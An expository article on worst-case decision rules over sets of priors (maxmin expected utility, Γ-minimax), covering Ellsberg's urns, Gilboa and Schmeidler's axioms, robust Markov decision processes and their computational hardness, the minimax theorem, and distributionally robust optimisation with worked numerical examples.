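# Worst-case decision rules over sets of priors: robustness to wrong models and its computational cost

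## Making decisions when the probabilities are in doubt

A worst-case decision rule over a set of priors chooses between actions when the agent does not fully trust any single probability distribution. The agent keeps a set of candidate distributions, finds each action's lowest expected payoff under any of them, and takes the action for which that lowest payoff is highest. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, and statisticians call it Γ-maximin. Robust control in engineering and robust planning in computer science use the same idea. Computing the rule's choice can be trivial or infeasible, depending on the set of distributions.

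### Expected utility, models and priors

The worst-case rule modifies an older rule, which is to maximise expected utility. Under the older rule, the agent assigns each outcome a number called its utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the action with the largest sum. If utility equals the amount paid, a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.55 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 5.5, so it beats a sure payment of 4.

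Probabilities come in at two levels. A *model* is a complete probabilistic description of how outcomes follow from actions, for instance "this coin lands heads 60% of the time, whatever happened before". A *prior* is a probability distribution over models, which the agent holds before it sees any data. Write θ for a model, $p(\theta)$ for the weight that the prior puts on it, and $p_\theta(o \mid a)$ for the probability that model θ gives to outcome $o$ after action $a$. The expected utility of the action is then

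$$E_p[u(a)] = \sum_\theta p(\theta) \sum_o p_\theta(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

The inner sum is the expected utility if θ is the true model, and the outer sum averages over the models. When data arrive, Bayes' rule leaves the models unchanged but multiplies each model's weight by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

All this needs a prior, and the choice of action can be very sensitive to it. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives a small example. An agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and it must take one of six bets. Bet 2 has the highest expected payoff if the probability is below 0.4, bet 3 if it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and bet 1 if it is above two thirds. All three ranges overlap with the agent's interval, so the bet it takes depends largely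 on which single probability it settles on.

### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Under *risk*, the agent knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as with dice. Under *ambiguity*, the agent does not know which probabilities are right.

People treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also holds 100 balls, black or red, in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins 100 dollars. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, yet prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability for urn B can produce this pattern. If the probability of black in urn B is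 below one half, the probability of red is above one half, so the bet on red from urn B should beat both bets on urn A.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the subject has too little information about urn B to form a single prior, and therefore considers a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. Suppose the chance of black ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across the set, and utility is measured in dollars. Each bet on urn B is then worth $40, and each bet on urn A is worth $50.

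Putting a prior on whatever the agent does not know, as a committed Bayesian would, makes the problem well defined, but the decision may then depend on a prior the agent has no reason to prefer. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) considers boxes of coloured marbles, where the agent knows the payoffs of some colours but not of blue. A uniform prior over −1, 0 and +1 for each blue marble gives the unknown box an expected payoff of zero, so an agent that cares only about expected payoffs is indifferent between it and a known box that is also worth zero. That indifference comes from the uniform prior, and nothing in the box supports that prior over a lopsided one. Even Leonard Savage, whose axioms underpin expected utility with subjective probabilities, was uneasy about this. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, by Hansen and Sargent, quotes him telling Karl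 Popper in 1957 that he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness if he knew one, but despaired of finding it.

### The maxmin rule

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the *ambiguity set*, the set of priors that the agent takes seriously. The maxmin rule chooses an action that solves

$$\max_{a} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; E_P[u(a)].$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this formula from axioms about preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (*Journal of Mathematical Economics*, 1989). If the set has one member, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule ranks actions only by their worst outcomes.

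Suppose an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which of two models is correct. Action A yields a utility of 10 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, while action B yields 4 under both. The agent's set of priors gives model 1 probabilities from 0.3 to 0.8. A's expected utility is 10 times the probability of model 1, so its worst case is 3. B's expected utility is 4 under every prior, so the worst-case rule selects B. An agent with a single prior of 0.55 on model 1, the midpoint of the interval, would choose A.

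Choosing B over A gains 1 if the right weight is 0.3, but loses 1.5 if it is 0.55 and 4 if it is 0.8. Whether B is a sensible precaution depends on how seriously one takes the low end of the interval. Here only the lower limit determines the rule's choice. Raising the upper limit from 0.8 to 0.99 changes nothing, but raising the lower limit above 0.4 makes the rule switch to A.

In Troffaes' coin problem the rule does something odder.

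| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 |

The rule selects bet 5, although bet 5 is not the best choice under any single probability of heads. The minimum also falls in different places for different bets: the worst probability for bet 2 is 0.70, and for bet 3 it is 0.28. So the maxmin agent does not adopt one gloomy belief and then maximise against it, at least not when it must name a single bet. (A lottery that takes bet 2 one time in five and bet 3 otherwise guarantees 2.4, slightly more than bet 5. Randomising matters a good deal once one treats the problem as a game.)

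### Doubt about the prior and doubt about the model

The term "set of probabilities" has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean a set of priors, which extends Bayesian thinking, or a set of possible distributions of the data themselves, as in the minimax approach to statistics that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Gilboa and Schmeidler noted that their theorem can be read either way.

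On the first reading, the models are fixed, one of them is true, and the agent doubts only how to weigh them. For a single decision without data, this hardly differs from having a set of models with no priors. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so the worst case over all priors on some models equals the worst case over the models. The two differ when the agent can learn. The agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule, and as Grau-Moya and colleagues describe, the priors grow more alike as data accumulate, until minimising over them makes almost no difference and ambiguity has turned into risk. This is usually expected but not guaranteed. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) studies a maxmin agent that decides when to stop gathering information, and finds cases in which it is rational not to learn at all, so the ambiguity remains.

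On the second reading, "nature", an imaginary opponent, may pick any model from the set, and the agent has no weights on the models to update. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes an agent that has a prior over two possible states of the world and wants to learn which is the true one. It sees the results of repeated trials, but knows only that the process generating them belongs to some set, which includes a process whose results are independent of the state. Ten positive results may therefore be strong evidence or none. The agent cannot apply Bayes' rule because it does not know the probability of the data in each state.

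In an example simplified from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a machine has two levers, one of which pays 1 and the other nothing. The agent's priors give the left lever a probability between 0.3 and 0.8 of being the one that pays. If the wiring is fixed, one pull reveals which lever pays, so every prior in the set moves to certainty and the agent wins every later round. If nature can rewire the machine before each pull, past pulls give no information about the next one, and the best guarantee is to win half the rounds on average by tossing a fair coin each time. The two possible machines are the same in both cases, so a definition of the problem must specify whether nature chooses once or before every pull, as well as list the models.

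Hansen and Sargent make a related distinction. They use "ambiguity" only for uncertainty about what weights to put on the models, and "misspecification" for doubt about whether the models give the right probabilities at all. In the broader usage, "ambiguity" covers both.

### Decisions over many steps

Most of the computational difficulty comes from planning, where each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has finite sets of states and actions, a reward for each step, and a *transition kernel* $P$, which gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. It is *stationary* if it depends only on the current state, and *history-dependent* if it also uses the past.

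The agent wants a high discounted return,

$$R(\pi, P) = E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole process stops after each step.

Consider a factory machine that is either working or broken, with γ = 0.5. When it works, the owner can run it hard, which earns 7 and breaks it with probability 0.4, or run it gently, which earns 4 and never breaks it. A broken machine costs 5 to repair and works again at the next step. The immediate rewards favour running hard, the risk of a repair speaks against it, and the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, settles the trade-off. It says that the value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what comes next:

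$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

The solution is $v(\text{working}) = 10$ and $v(\text{broken}) = 0$. With these values, running hard gives 7 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 10, running gently gives 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and repair gives −5 + 0.5 × 10 = 0. The owner should therefore run the machine hard.

Value iteration finds such values without guessing. It starts from zero for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For the machine, the largest error starts at 10 and then falls to 5, 1.9 and 0.95. Grand-Clément's notes prove that this method works for every finite MDP with a discounted return, and that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, even when compared with policies that remember the whole past.

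Now suppose the 0.4 is estimated from a few breakdowns, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8, always running hard is worth only about 7.1 from the working state, while always running gently is worth 8 whatever the breakdown rate. The worst-case choice is therefore to run gently. This is a *robust MDP*, an MDP in which the agent knows only that the kernel lies in an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$. The task is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximises the minimum of $R(\pi, P)$ over the kernels $P$ in $\mathcal{P}$.

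### What makes a computation hard

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Ordinary MDPs can be solved in polynomial time. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has about 10³⁰ stationary policies that do not randomise, far too many to try, but one round of value iteration takes about 20,000 multiplications. One can also write the Bellman equation as a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and there are polynomial-time methods for linear programs.

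For many other problems, nobody has found a polynomial-time method, although a proposed solution is quick to check. One example is deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem of this quickly checkable kind, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all of them. That would mean P = NP, which few researchers expect. The usual way to prove hardness is a *reduction*, which quickly translates each instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new problem whose answer also gives the answer to the original. Grand-Clément presents a reduction from the round-trip problem to *policy evaluation*, which means computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy in a robust MDP. NP-hardness describes a problem as a whole, so particular instances can still be easy, and approximate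 answers may take less computation.

The size of the ambiguity set is a poor guide to whether a problem is tractable. The coin problem has infinitely many priors, yet two calculations per bet suffice, because the expected payoff changes linearly with the probability of heads and so reaches its minimum at 0.28 or 0.70. Troffaes points out that a linear program gives the lowest expected utility when there are finitely many outcomes and finitely many linear constraints on the probabilities. But Grand-Clément reports that finding the policy with the best guarantee is NP-hard in general, even when the set contains only two kernels.

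Finding the best policy for a fixed kernel is easy, but finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, even though the return depends on the policy and the kernel in much the same way. Grand-Clément concludes that the difference must lie in the sets from which policies and kernels are chosen. An agent may combine any choice of action in one state with any choice in another. A set of kernels is called rectangular if it likewise lets the transition probabilities in each state be chosen independently of those in other states. Not every set does, since a high breakdown rate in one state may rule out a high one elsewhere. This raises the question of what an ambiguity set must look like for the worst case to be computable.

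## The worst-case rule as a game against nature

The worst-case rule treats a decision as a game in which the agent chooses an action and nature, an imaginary opponent, chooses the prior. For one decision and a finite list of priors, a small linear programme based on this game finds the choice the rule recommends. The rule began as such a game in statistics and later became a theory of how people choose.

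### From Wald to the three-colour urn

In 1945 Abraham Wald proposed judging a statistical procedure by its expected loss in the worst case and using the procedure for which this is smallest. Minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the smallest gain, so statisticians say "minimax" where economists say "maxmin". Wald's rule treats the problem as a game in which nature may pick any state that the statistician considers possible, however unlikely. In 1951 Herbert Robbins suggested a way to use vaguer knowledge about which states are likely. The statistician forms a set Γ of all the priors that fit the available information, and chooses the procedure with the smallest expected loss under the worst prior in Γ. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) describes this approach as a robust version of Bayesian statistics.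 Wald's rule is the case in which Γ contains every prior.

These were recommendations for statisticians. In 1961, Ellsberg used urn examples to suggest that ordinary people choose in a similar way. His three-colour urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. He considered four bets on the colour of one ball drawn from it.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
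|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Black | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

People usually choose red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an urn with the same proportions to show that no single prior fits both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires "black or yellow" to be more probable than "red or yellow", and because yellow is in both, black must then be more probable than red.

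The maxmin rule, by contrast, ranks both pairs as people usually do. The last column of the table shows each bet's minimum value over all priors that give red one third and divide the other two thirds between black and yellow in any way. A much smaller set also works. If the probability of black ranges only from 0.3 to 0.4, the bet on black is worth 3 against 3.33 for red, and "red or yellow" is worth 6 against 6.67 for "black or yellow". Any interval that extends to both sides of one third produces the same rankings.

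Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the many experiments that followed. These have mostly confirmed Ellsberg's prediction when people stand to gain. Some studies find that people prefer the unknown odds when they stand to lose, which the maxmin rule cannot explain. If the agent loses 10 whenever the colour it chose comes up, it loses 3.33 on average with red and could lose 6.67 on average with black, so it should still choose red.

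### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem characterizes the preferences that the maxmin formula describes. Most of its axioms also belong to expected utility theory: the agent can compare any two options, its comparisons are transitive, its preferences do not jump when probabilities change slightly, and it never prefers an option that is no better than the alternative in any state.

The two theories differ on the independence axiom. Under expected utility, an agent that likes option f at least as much as option g must also like a lottery between f and any third option h at least as much as the same lottery with g in place of f.

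The maxmin agent violates this in Ellsberg's urn. If a fair coin decides whether the agent holds the bet on red or the bet on yellow, the lowest expected payoff is 1.67, which occurs when the urn contains no yellow balls. If black replaces red, the agent wins with probability one third however the 60 balls are split between black and yellow, so this lottery is worth 3.33. The agent therefore prefers red to black but prefers the black-yellow lottery to the red-yellow one, because yellow hedges black but not red.

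Hansen and Sargent set out the two axioms that Gilboa and Schmeidler substituted for independence. One of them, *certainty independence*, requires independence only when h, the option mixed in, is a lottery whose odds do not depend on the unknown state. Mixing with such a lottery multiplies an option's expected utility under every prior by the same factor and adds the same amount, so the option's worst prior stays the same and the mixture provides no hedge.

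Under *uncertainty aversion*, an agent who is indifferent between two options must like any lottery between them with known odds at least as much as either option. The bets on black and yellow are an extreme case, since each has a worst case of 0 but an even lottery between them has a worst case of 3.33.

An agent that satisfies all these axioms ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The set is closed and *convex* (it contains every weighted average of its members), and Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the agent's preferences determine it uniquely. The theorem derives the set from the agent's choices and does not specify which priors the agent ought to include.

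### Randomising and the minimax theorem

A simple example of hedging with a coin has two actions and two states. Action 1 gives a payoff of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action 2 gives 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. If the agent knows nothing about which state holds, either action on its own guarantees only 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of 5 in each state, and therefore under every prior.

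Tossing a coin raises the guaranteed payoff only if nature chooses the state before the coin lands. If nature sees the result first, it can always choose the state in which the selected action yields 0, and the guarantee falls back to 0.

The order of moves matters more generally. Let $x$ be a *mixed action*, a lottery over actions, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of priors. The agent can secure the left-hand side below if it moves first, and it gets the right-hand side if nature moves first.

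$$\max_x \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[u(x)] \;\le\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \max_x E_P[u(x)]$$

The inequality always holds because moving second is never a disadvantage. Without a coin, the two sides in the example are 0 and 5. The second is 5 because nature's best opening move is to make the states equally likely, and either action then earns 5. Allowing a coin raises the first side from 0 to 5, so the two sides are equal.

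The *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. John von Neumann proved it in 1928 for games in which each player has finitely many moves and may randomise, and Ky Fan and Maurice Sion extended it in the 1950s. For a decision with finitely many actions and states, the two sides are equal whenever the agent may randomise and the set of priors is closed and convex, because expected utility is linear in the lottery and in the prior.

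There is then a *saddle point*, a mixed action $x^*$ and a prior $P^*$ such that neither side gains by changing its move alone. For every mixed action $x$ and every prior $P$ in the set,

$$E_{P^*}[u(x)] \;\le\; E_{P^*}[u(x^*)] \;\le\; E_P[u(x^*)].$$

The right-hand inequality means that $P^*$ is the worst prior for $x^*$, and the left-hand one means that $x^*$ is the best reply to $P^*$. $P^*$ is called the *least favourable prior*, and a Bayesian who held it could make the robust choice, $x^*$.

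This explains why the agent in Troffaes's coin problem chose a bet that is not optimal under any probability of heads. It did so only because it had to name a single bet. The lottery over bets 2 and 3, which earns 2.4 whatever the coin's bias, is optimal for one prior, the least favourable probability of heads, which is 0.4. At that probability, bets 2 and 3 both earn 2.4 and every other bet earns less.

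Knowing the least favourable prior is not enough to choose well, however. At 0.4, bet 2 alone is also a best reply, but it guarantees only 1.20. The least favourable prior also depends on the available options. In Ellsberg's urn, any prior that gives black at most one third is least favourable for the choice between red and black, while any prior that gives black at least one third is least favourable for the other pair of bets. A prior of one third on each colour makes both of the usual choices optimal, but only as ties, whereas the maxmin agent strictly prefers them. So each robust choice can be optimal for some prior even though no single prior reproduces the agent's preferences.

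### Solving the game as a linear programme

Suppose the agent has a finite list of priors, and let $U_k(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ under prior $k$. The agent chooses probabilities $x_a$ for its actions and a number $t$, the payoff it can guarantee:

$$\max_{x,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_a U_k(a) \ge t \;\text{ for every } k, \qquad \sum_a x_a = 1, \quad x_a \ge 0.$$

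Each constraint requires the mixed action to earn at least $t$ under a different prior. With $m$ actions and $K$ priors, there are $m + 1$ variables and $K$ constraints, so the agent can solve the problem in polynomial time. For the payoffs (10, 0) and (0, 10), with two priors that each put probability 1 on a different state, the constraints are $10x \ge t$ and $10(1 - x) \ge t$. The solution is $x = 0.5$ and $t = 5$.

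In Troffaes' coin problem, the agent needs constraints only for the two ends of the interval, 0.28 and 0.70. If a mixed action has expected utility of at least $t$ under each listed prior, it also does under any weighted average of them, because its expected utility there is the same weighted average of its expected utilities under the listed priors. Adding mixtures of the priors therefore changes neither the guarantee nor the choice. An infinite set of priors is no harder to handle than a finite one if the agent can list its corners and there are not too many of them.

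The mixtures do matter for nature's side. Every linear programme has a partner, its *dual*, with the same optimal value. Here the dual chooses weights $y_k$ on the priors so as to make the agent's best reply as poor as possible:

$$\min_{y,\,s}\; s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k y_k U_k(a) \le s \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \sum_k y_k = 1, \quad y_k \ge 0.$$

The two values agree by the minimax theorem for this finite case, and averaging the priors with the optimal weights gives the least favourable prior. In the coin problem, the weights are 5/7 on 0.28 and 2/7 on 0.70, so the least favourable prior is 0.4. Nature would do worse if it had to move first and could choose only 0.28 or 0.70, because the agent would reply with bet 2 to 0.28 and bet 1 to 0.70, and earn at least 2.8.

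### Computing Γ-minimax choices

Often the agent has only bounds on some probabilities or expected values, not a list of priors. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, study this case for an agent that must pick a single decision without randomising. The standard method solves one linear programme per decision to find the distribution within the bounds that gives that decision its lowest expected payoff.

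The algorithm can avoid most of this work. The bounds are the same for every decision, so one distribution that satisfies them can be the starting point for all the programmes. As it runs, the solver keeps a lower and an upper limit on the value it is computing. Once the upper limit for a decision falls below the best guarantee found so far, the algorithm can discard that decision without finishing the calculation. Trying the decisions in order of their expected payoff under some distribution in the set, highest first, helps because good decisions then tend to come early.

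Nakharutai and colleagues tested this on random problems with up to 1,024 decisions and 1,024 outcomes, repeating each setting 1,000 times. Their algorithms were faster than the standard method when there were no more bounds than decisions or outcomes, and the gains were largest on big problems. When the bounds far outnumbered both, the standard method was faster because finding the common starting point took too long.

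Statistical estimation is harder, because an estimator is a whole function from data to estimates. Let $R(d, \theta)$ be the expected loss of estimator $d$ if model θ is true. A Γ-minimax estimator solves

$$\min_d \max_{p \in \Gamma} \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, R(d, \theta).$$

Statisticians have found exact solutions in special cases, such as estimating a normal mean known to lie in a short interval. Qiu and Luedtke compute approximate solutions for much more general models. They define Γ by *generalised moment constraints*, which limit the prior average of chosen features of the model. For instance, the constraints can require that the prior mean of some quantity lies between 45 and 50, and that the quantity itself lies between 40 and 55 with a prior probability of at least 95%.

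All these constraints are linear in the prior, so if a finite grid replaces the infinite space of models, a linear programme finds the worst prior for any given estimator. The estimator in the experiments is a neural network. The training algorithm finds the worst prior for the current network, adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the expected loss under that prior, and repeats. From time to time it enlarges the grid, favouring models that fit the prior information and on which the current estimator does badly.

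Nature's half of this game is easy to solve, but the statistician's is hard because the loss is not a convex function of the network's weights. Qiu and Luedtke prove that on a fixed grid their gradient method comes close to a local minimum of the worst-case loss, which may not be the global minimum. They also analyse *fictitious play*, in which each side repeatedly makes its best reply to the average of the other's past moves. If a saddle point exists, the worst-case loss of fictitious play converges to the minimax value under mild conditions, but every step requires a full search for the best estimator. The resulting rule picks an estimator at random from those found, although with a convex loss such as squared error and a convex class of estimators, averaging them gives a single estimator that does at least as well.

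In one experiment, estimators used 100 observations to predict how many new categories would appear in the next 200. The population had 188 categories, and the expected answer was about 48. Two existing estimators had mean squared errors of 265 and 146. The Γ-minimax estimator had an error of 22 with the constraints given above, 56 with looser ones and 76 with very loose ones. The setup gave the new method an advantage, because all three sets of constraints were centred close to the right answer and the older estimators could not use them. The gains were much smaller in a second experiment, which involved estimating entropy, where a good estimator already existed. With very loose constraints, the Γ-minimax estimator did slightly worse on the true population than that older estimator.

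### Pessimism or rational caution

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that planning for the worst case is a mistake, at least as an account of rational choice. If they are right, an algorithm for it is of little use. They adopt a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler's own later work, by which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analysed. They argue that Ellsberg's choices look harmless in isolation, but that the same preferences lead to embarrassing behaviour over time. The agent may let money it has already spent affect its decision, or refuse free information. They also deny that a set of priors is a belief in the usual sense, since they see no satisfactory way to update such a set on the facts alone.

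Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the urn choices as a misapplied habit. In daily life, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have rigged it, so people learn to avoid such bets. They then do the same in the laboratory, where nobody has rigged anything. On this view, treating the problem as a game is sensible when there is a real opponent but a mistake when the outcome depends only on nature.

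Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that economists have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity, but rejects the charge of extreme pessimism. That charge treats the worst prior as the agent's belief, when the agent's belief is the whole set. The urn example supports Nehring. The worst prior for the bet on black has no black balls, and the worst prior for the bet on "red or yellow" has no yellow ones, so an agent could not consistently believe both.

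This does not justify the maxmin rule, however. Nehring holds that the rational response to ambiguity is robustness, which means giving due weight to every reasonable prior. The maxmin rule is only "semi-rational" in his view because it can put all its weight on one extreme. For example, in the previous section's choice between action A, which pays 10 or nothing, and action B, which always pays 4, the rule used only the lowest probability of getting 10.

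Nehring's tentative alternative scores each option under each extreme prior, on a scale from the worst reasonable option to the best, and selects the option whose lowest score is highest. Here it selects a fair coin toss between A and B, which earns 3.5 on average if the probability of the 10 is 0.3 and 6 if it is 0.8. Under this rule, adding a new option can reverse the choice between two old ones. Nehring describes the computational complexity of such choices as daunting.

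*Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2008) offers a more sympathetic reading of the maxmin rule. It calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. In Ellsberg's urn, neither red nor black is at least as good as the other under every prior, so choosing between them requires a further criterion. As Nehring notes, the paper gets the maxmin rule by adding an axiom of caution, which requires taking a sure option unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every prior. So the critics are right that the rule contains an attitude as well as a belief. But picking one prior also goes beyond the evidence, and in their *Rejoinder* (2009) Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian methods do not specify what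 makes a belief reasonable.

The designer of a decision procedure can set part of this dispute aside, because the number $t$ in the linear programme is a guarantee that holds under every prior in the set, even if nobody believes any of them. Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on what the agent gives up for it.

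## One-stage problems: describing the set and finding the worst distribution

The linear programme for the game against nature needs a finite list of priors, or a set of priors with few corners, but the agent often has neither. A shop may have a few weeks of sales figures and believe only that next week's demand follows a distribution close to the one in the figures. Infinitely many distributions are that close, and if demand can take any value in a range, specifying even one of them can take infinitely many numbers. *Distributionally robust optimisation* studies such problems. Its main tool is duality, which replaces the search for the worst distribution with a search over a few numbers.

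Most of this literature counts losses instead of utilities, so the maximum and the minimum change places. Let $Z$ be the uncertain outcome and $\ell(x,Z)$ the loss if the agent has chosen $x$. The agent solves

$$\min_x \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; E_P[\ell(x,Z)].$$

In a one-stage problem, the decision maker chooses only once, before learning $Z$. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. They call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem", and most of the difficulty lies in solving it.

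Suppose that an accident causes a loss of 1 and that the agent's best estimate, the *nominal* distribution $\hat P$, gives it a probability of 0.1. The nominal expected loss is then 0.1. The worst-case expected loss depends on the set of distributions.

### Contamination and moment constraints

In a *contamination set*, nature must keep the nominal distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ but may use any distribution it likes with probability ε. It will put that share on the worst outcome, so

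$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[\ell(x,Z)] = (1-\varepsilon)\,E_{\hat P}[\ell(x,Z)] + \varepsilon \max_z \ell(x,z).$$

With ε = 0.05, the accident probability rises to 0.145. Peter Huber used a mixture of this kind in the 1960s to model data in which some observations come from an arbitrary source. The agent minimises a weighted average of its ordinary expected loss and its worst possible loss, which is rarely much harder than minimising either one alone. But if the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite however small ε is.

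*Moment constraints*, like those of Qiu and Luedtke, need no nominal distribution. They limit averages such as the mean and the variance, and allow any distribution that meets those limits. Suppose the load on a server is never negative and averages 10, and the agent fears a load of 50 or more. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean divided by the threshold, which is 0.2. The worst distribution has a load of 50 with probability 0.2 and no load otherwise.

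Duality gives the same answer without any search over distributions. Let the loss be 1 if the load reaches 50 and 0 if it does not, and draw a straight line $a + bz$ that is nowhere below the loss. Under every distribution with mean 10, the expected loss is then at most $a + 10b$. The line $z/50$ qualifies, since it is 0 at a load of 0 and 1 at a load of 50, and it gives a bound of 0.2. The two-point distribution attains this bound, so no other line can do better. In general, for a set that fixes the averages of some features $f(Z)$ at $m$,

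$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[\ell(x,Z)] = \min_{a,b}\,\big\{a + b\cdot m \;:\; a + b\cdot f(z) \ge \ell(x,z) \text{ for every possible } z\big\}$$

under mild conditions. The left side ranges over all distributions in the set, and the right side over one number for each constraint plus one more. The right side is also a minimisation, so the agent can choose $x$, $a$ and $b$ together, and the game becomes a single optimisation problem. The remaining difficulty is the condition that the inequality must hold "for every possible $z$".

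Knowing more moments shrinks the set. If the agent also knows that the standard deviation is 10, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a load at least 40 away from the mean to 1/16. For a quantity that may be negative, Kuhn and colleagues give a distribution that attains this limit. It puts probability 1/32 on each of −30 and 50, and 15/16 on 10. Nobody would expect a real load to follow this distribution, but moment sets always contain such distributions, even when plenty of data rule them out, because very different distributions can have the same moments.

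### Divergence balls

The alternative is to allow every distribution within some distance of the nominal one, and to shrink that distance as data accumulate. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of $P$ from $\hat P$ is

$$D(P\,\|\,\hat P) = \sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}.$$

The divergence between two distributions is zero if they are equal and grows as they become more different. The ambiguity set contains every $P$ whose divergence from the reference distribution is at most the radius ρ.

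To find the worst case, pick any λ > 0 and tilt the nominal distribution towards high losses, with $P_\lambda(z)$ proportional to $\hat P(z)\,e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}$. Expanding $D(P\,\|\,P_\lambda)$ and rearranging gives, for every $P$,

$$E_P[\ell] = \lambda D(P\,\|\,\hat P) + \lambda \log E_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big] - \lambda D(P\,\|\,P_\lambda).$$

Inside the ball the first term is at most λρ, and the last term is never positive, so the first two terms bound the expected loss. The bound is exact if $P = P_\lambda$ and the divergence of $P_\lambda$ is exactly ρ. Some λ achieves this unless the ball is big enough to let nature put all the probability on the worst outcomes, and in that case the bound becomes exact as λ approaches 0. Hence

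$$\max_{D(P\|\hat P)\le\rho} E_P[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \lambda\log E_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

For the accident, with ρ = 0.05, the expression in braces is $0.05\lambda + \lambda\log(0.9 + 0.1e^{1/\lambda})$. Its value at any λ > 0 is a valid upper bound on the accident probability. The bound is 0.226 at λ = 2 and 0.209 at λ = 1, and it is tightest near λ = 1.17, where it is about 0.207. Tilting the nominal distribution with that λ gives a distribution with accident probability 0.207 and divergence 0.05 from the nominal one, so it is the worst distribution in the set.

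When the nominal distribution consists of a thousand data points, the formula averages a thousand exponentials and adds only one variable, λ. If the loss is convex in $x$, the formula is convex in $x$ and λ together, so standard methods find the best decision.

Other divergences replace the logarithm with another convex function φ and average $\phi(P(z)/\hat P(z))$ under the nominal distribution. Their duals have a similar form, with φ*, the convex conjugate of φ, in place of the exponential:

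$$\inf_{\lambda>0,\,\eta}\Big\{\eta + \lambda\rho + \lambda E_{\hat P}\Big[\phi^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

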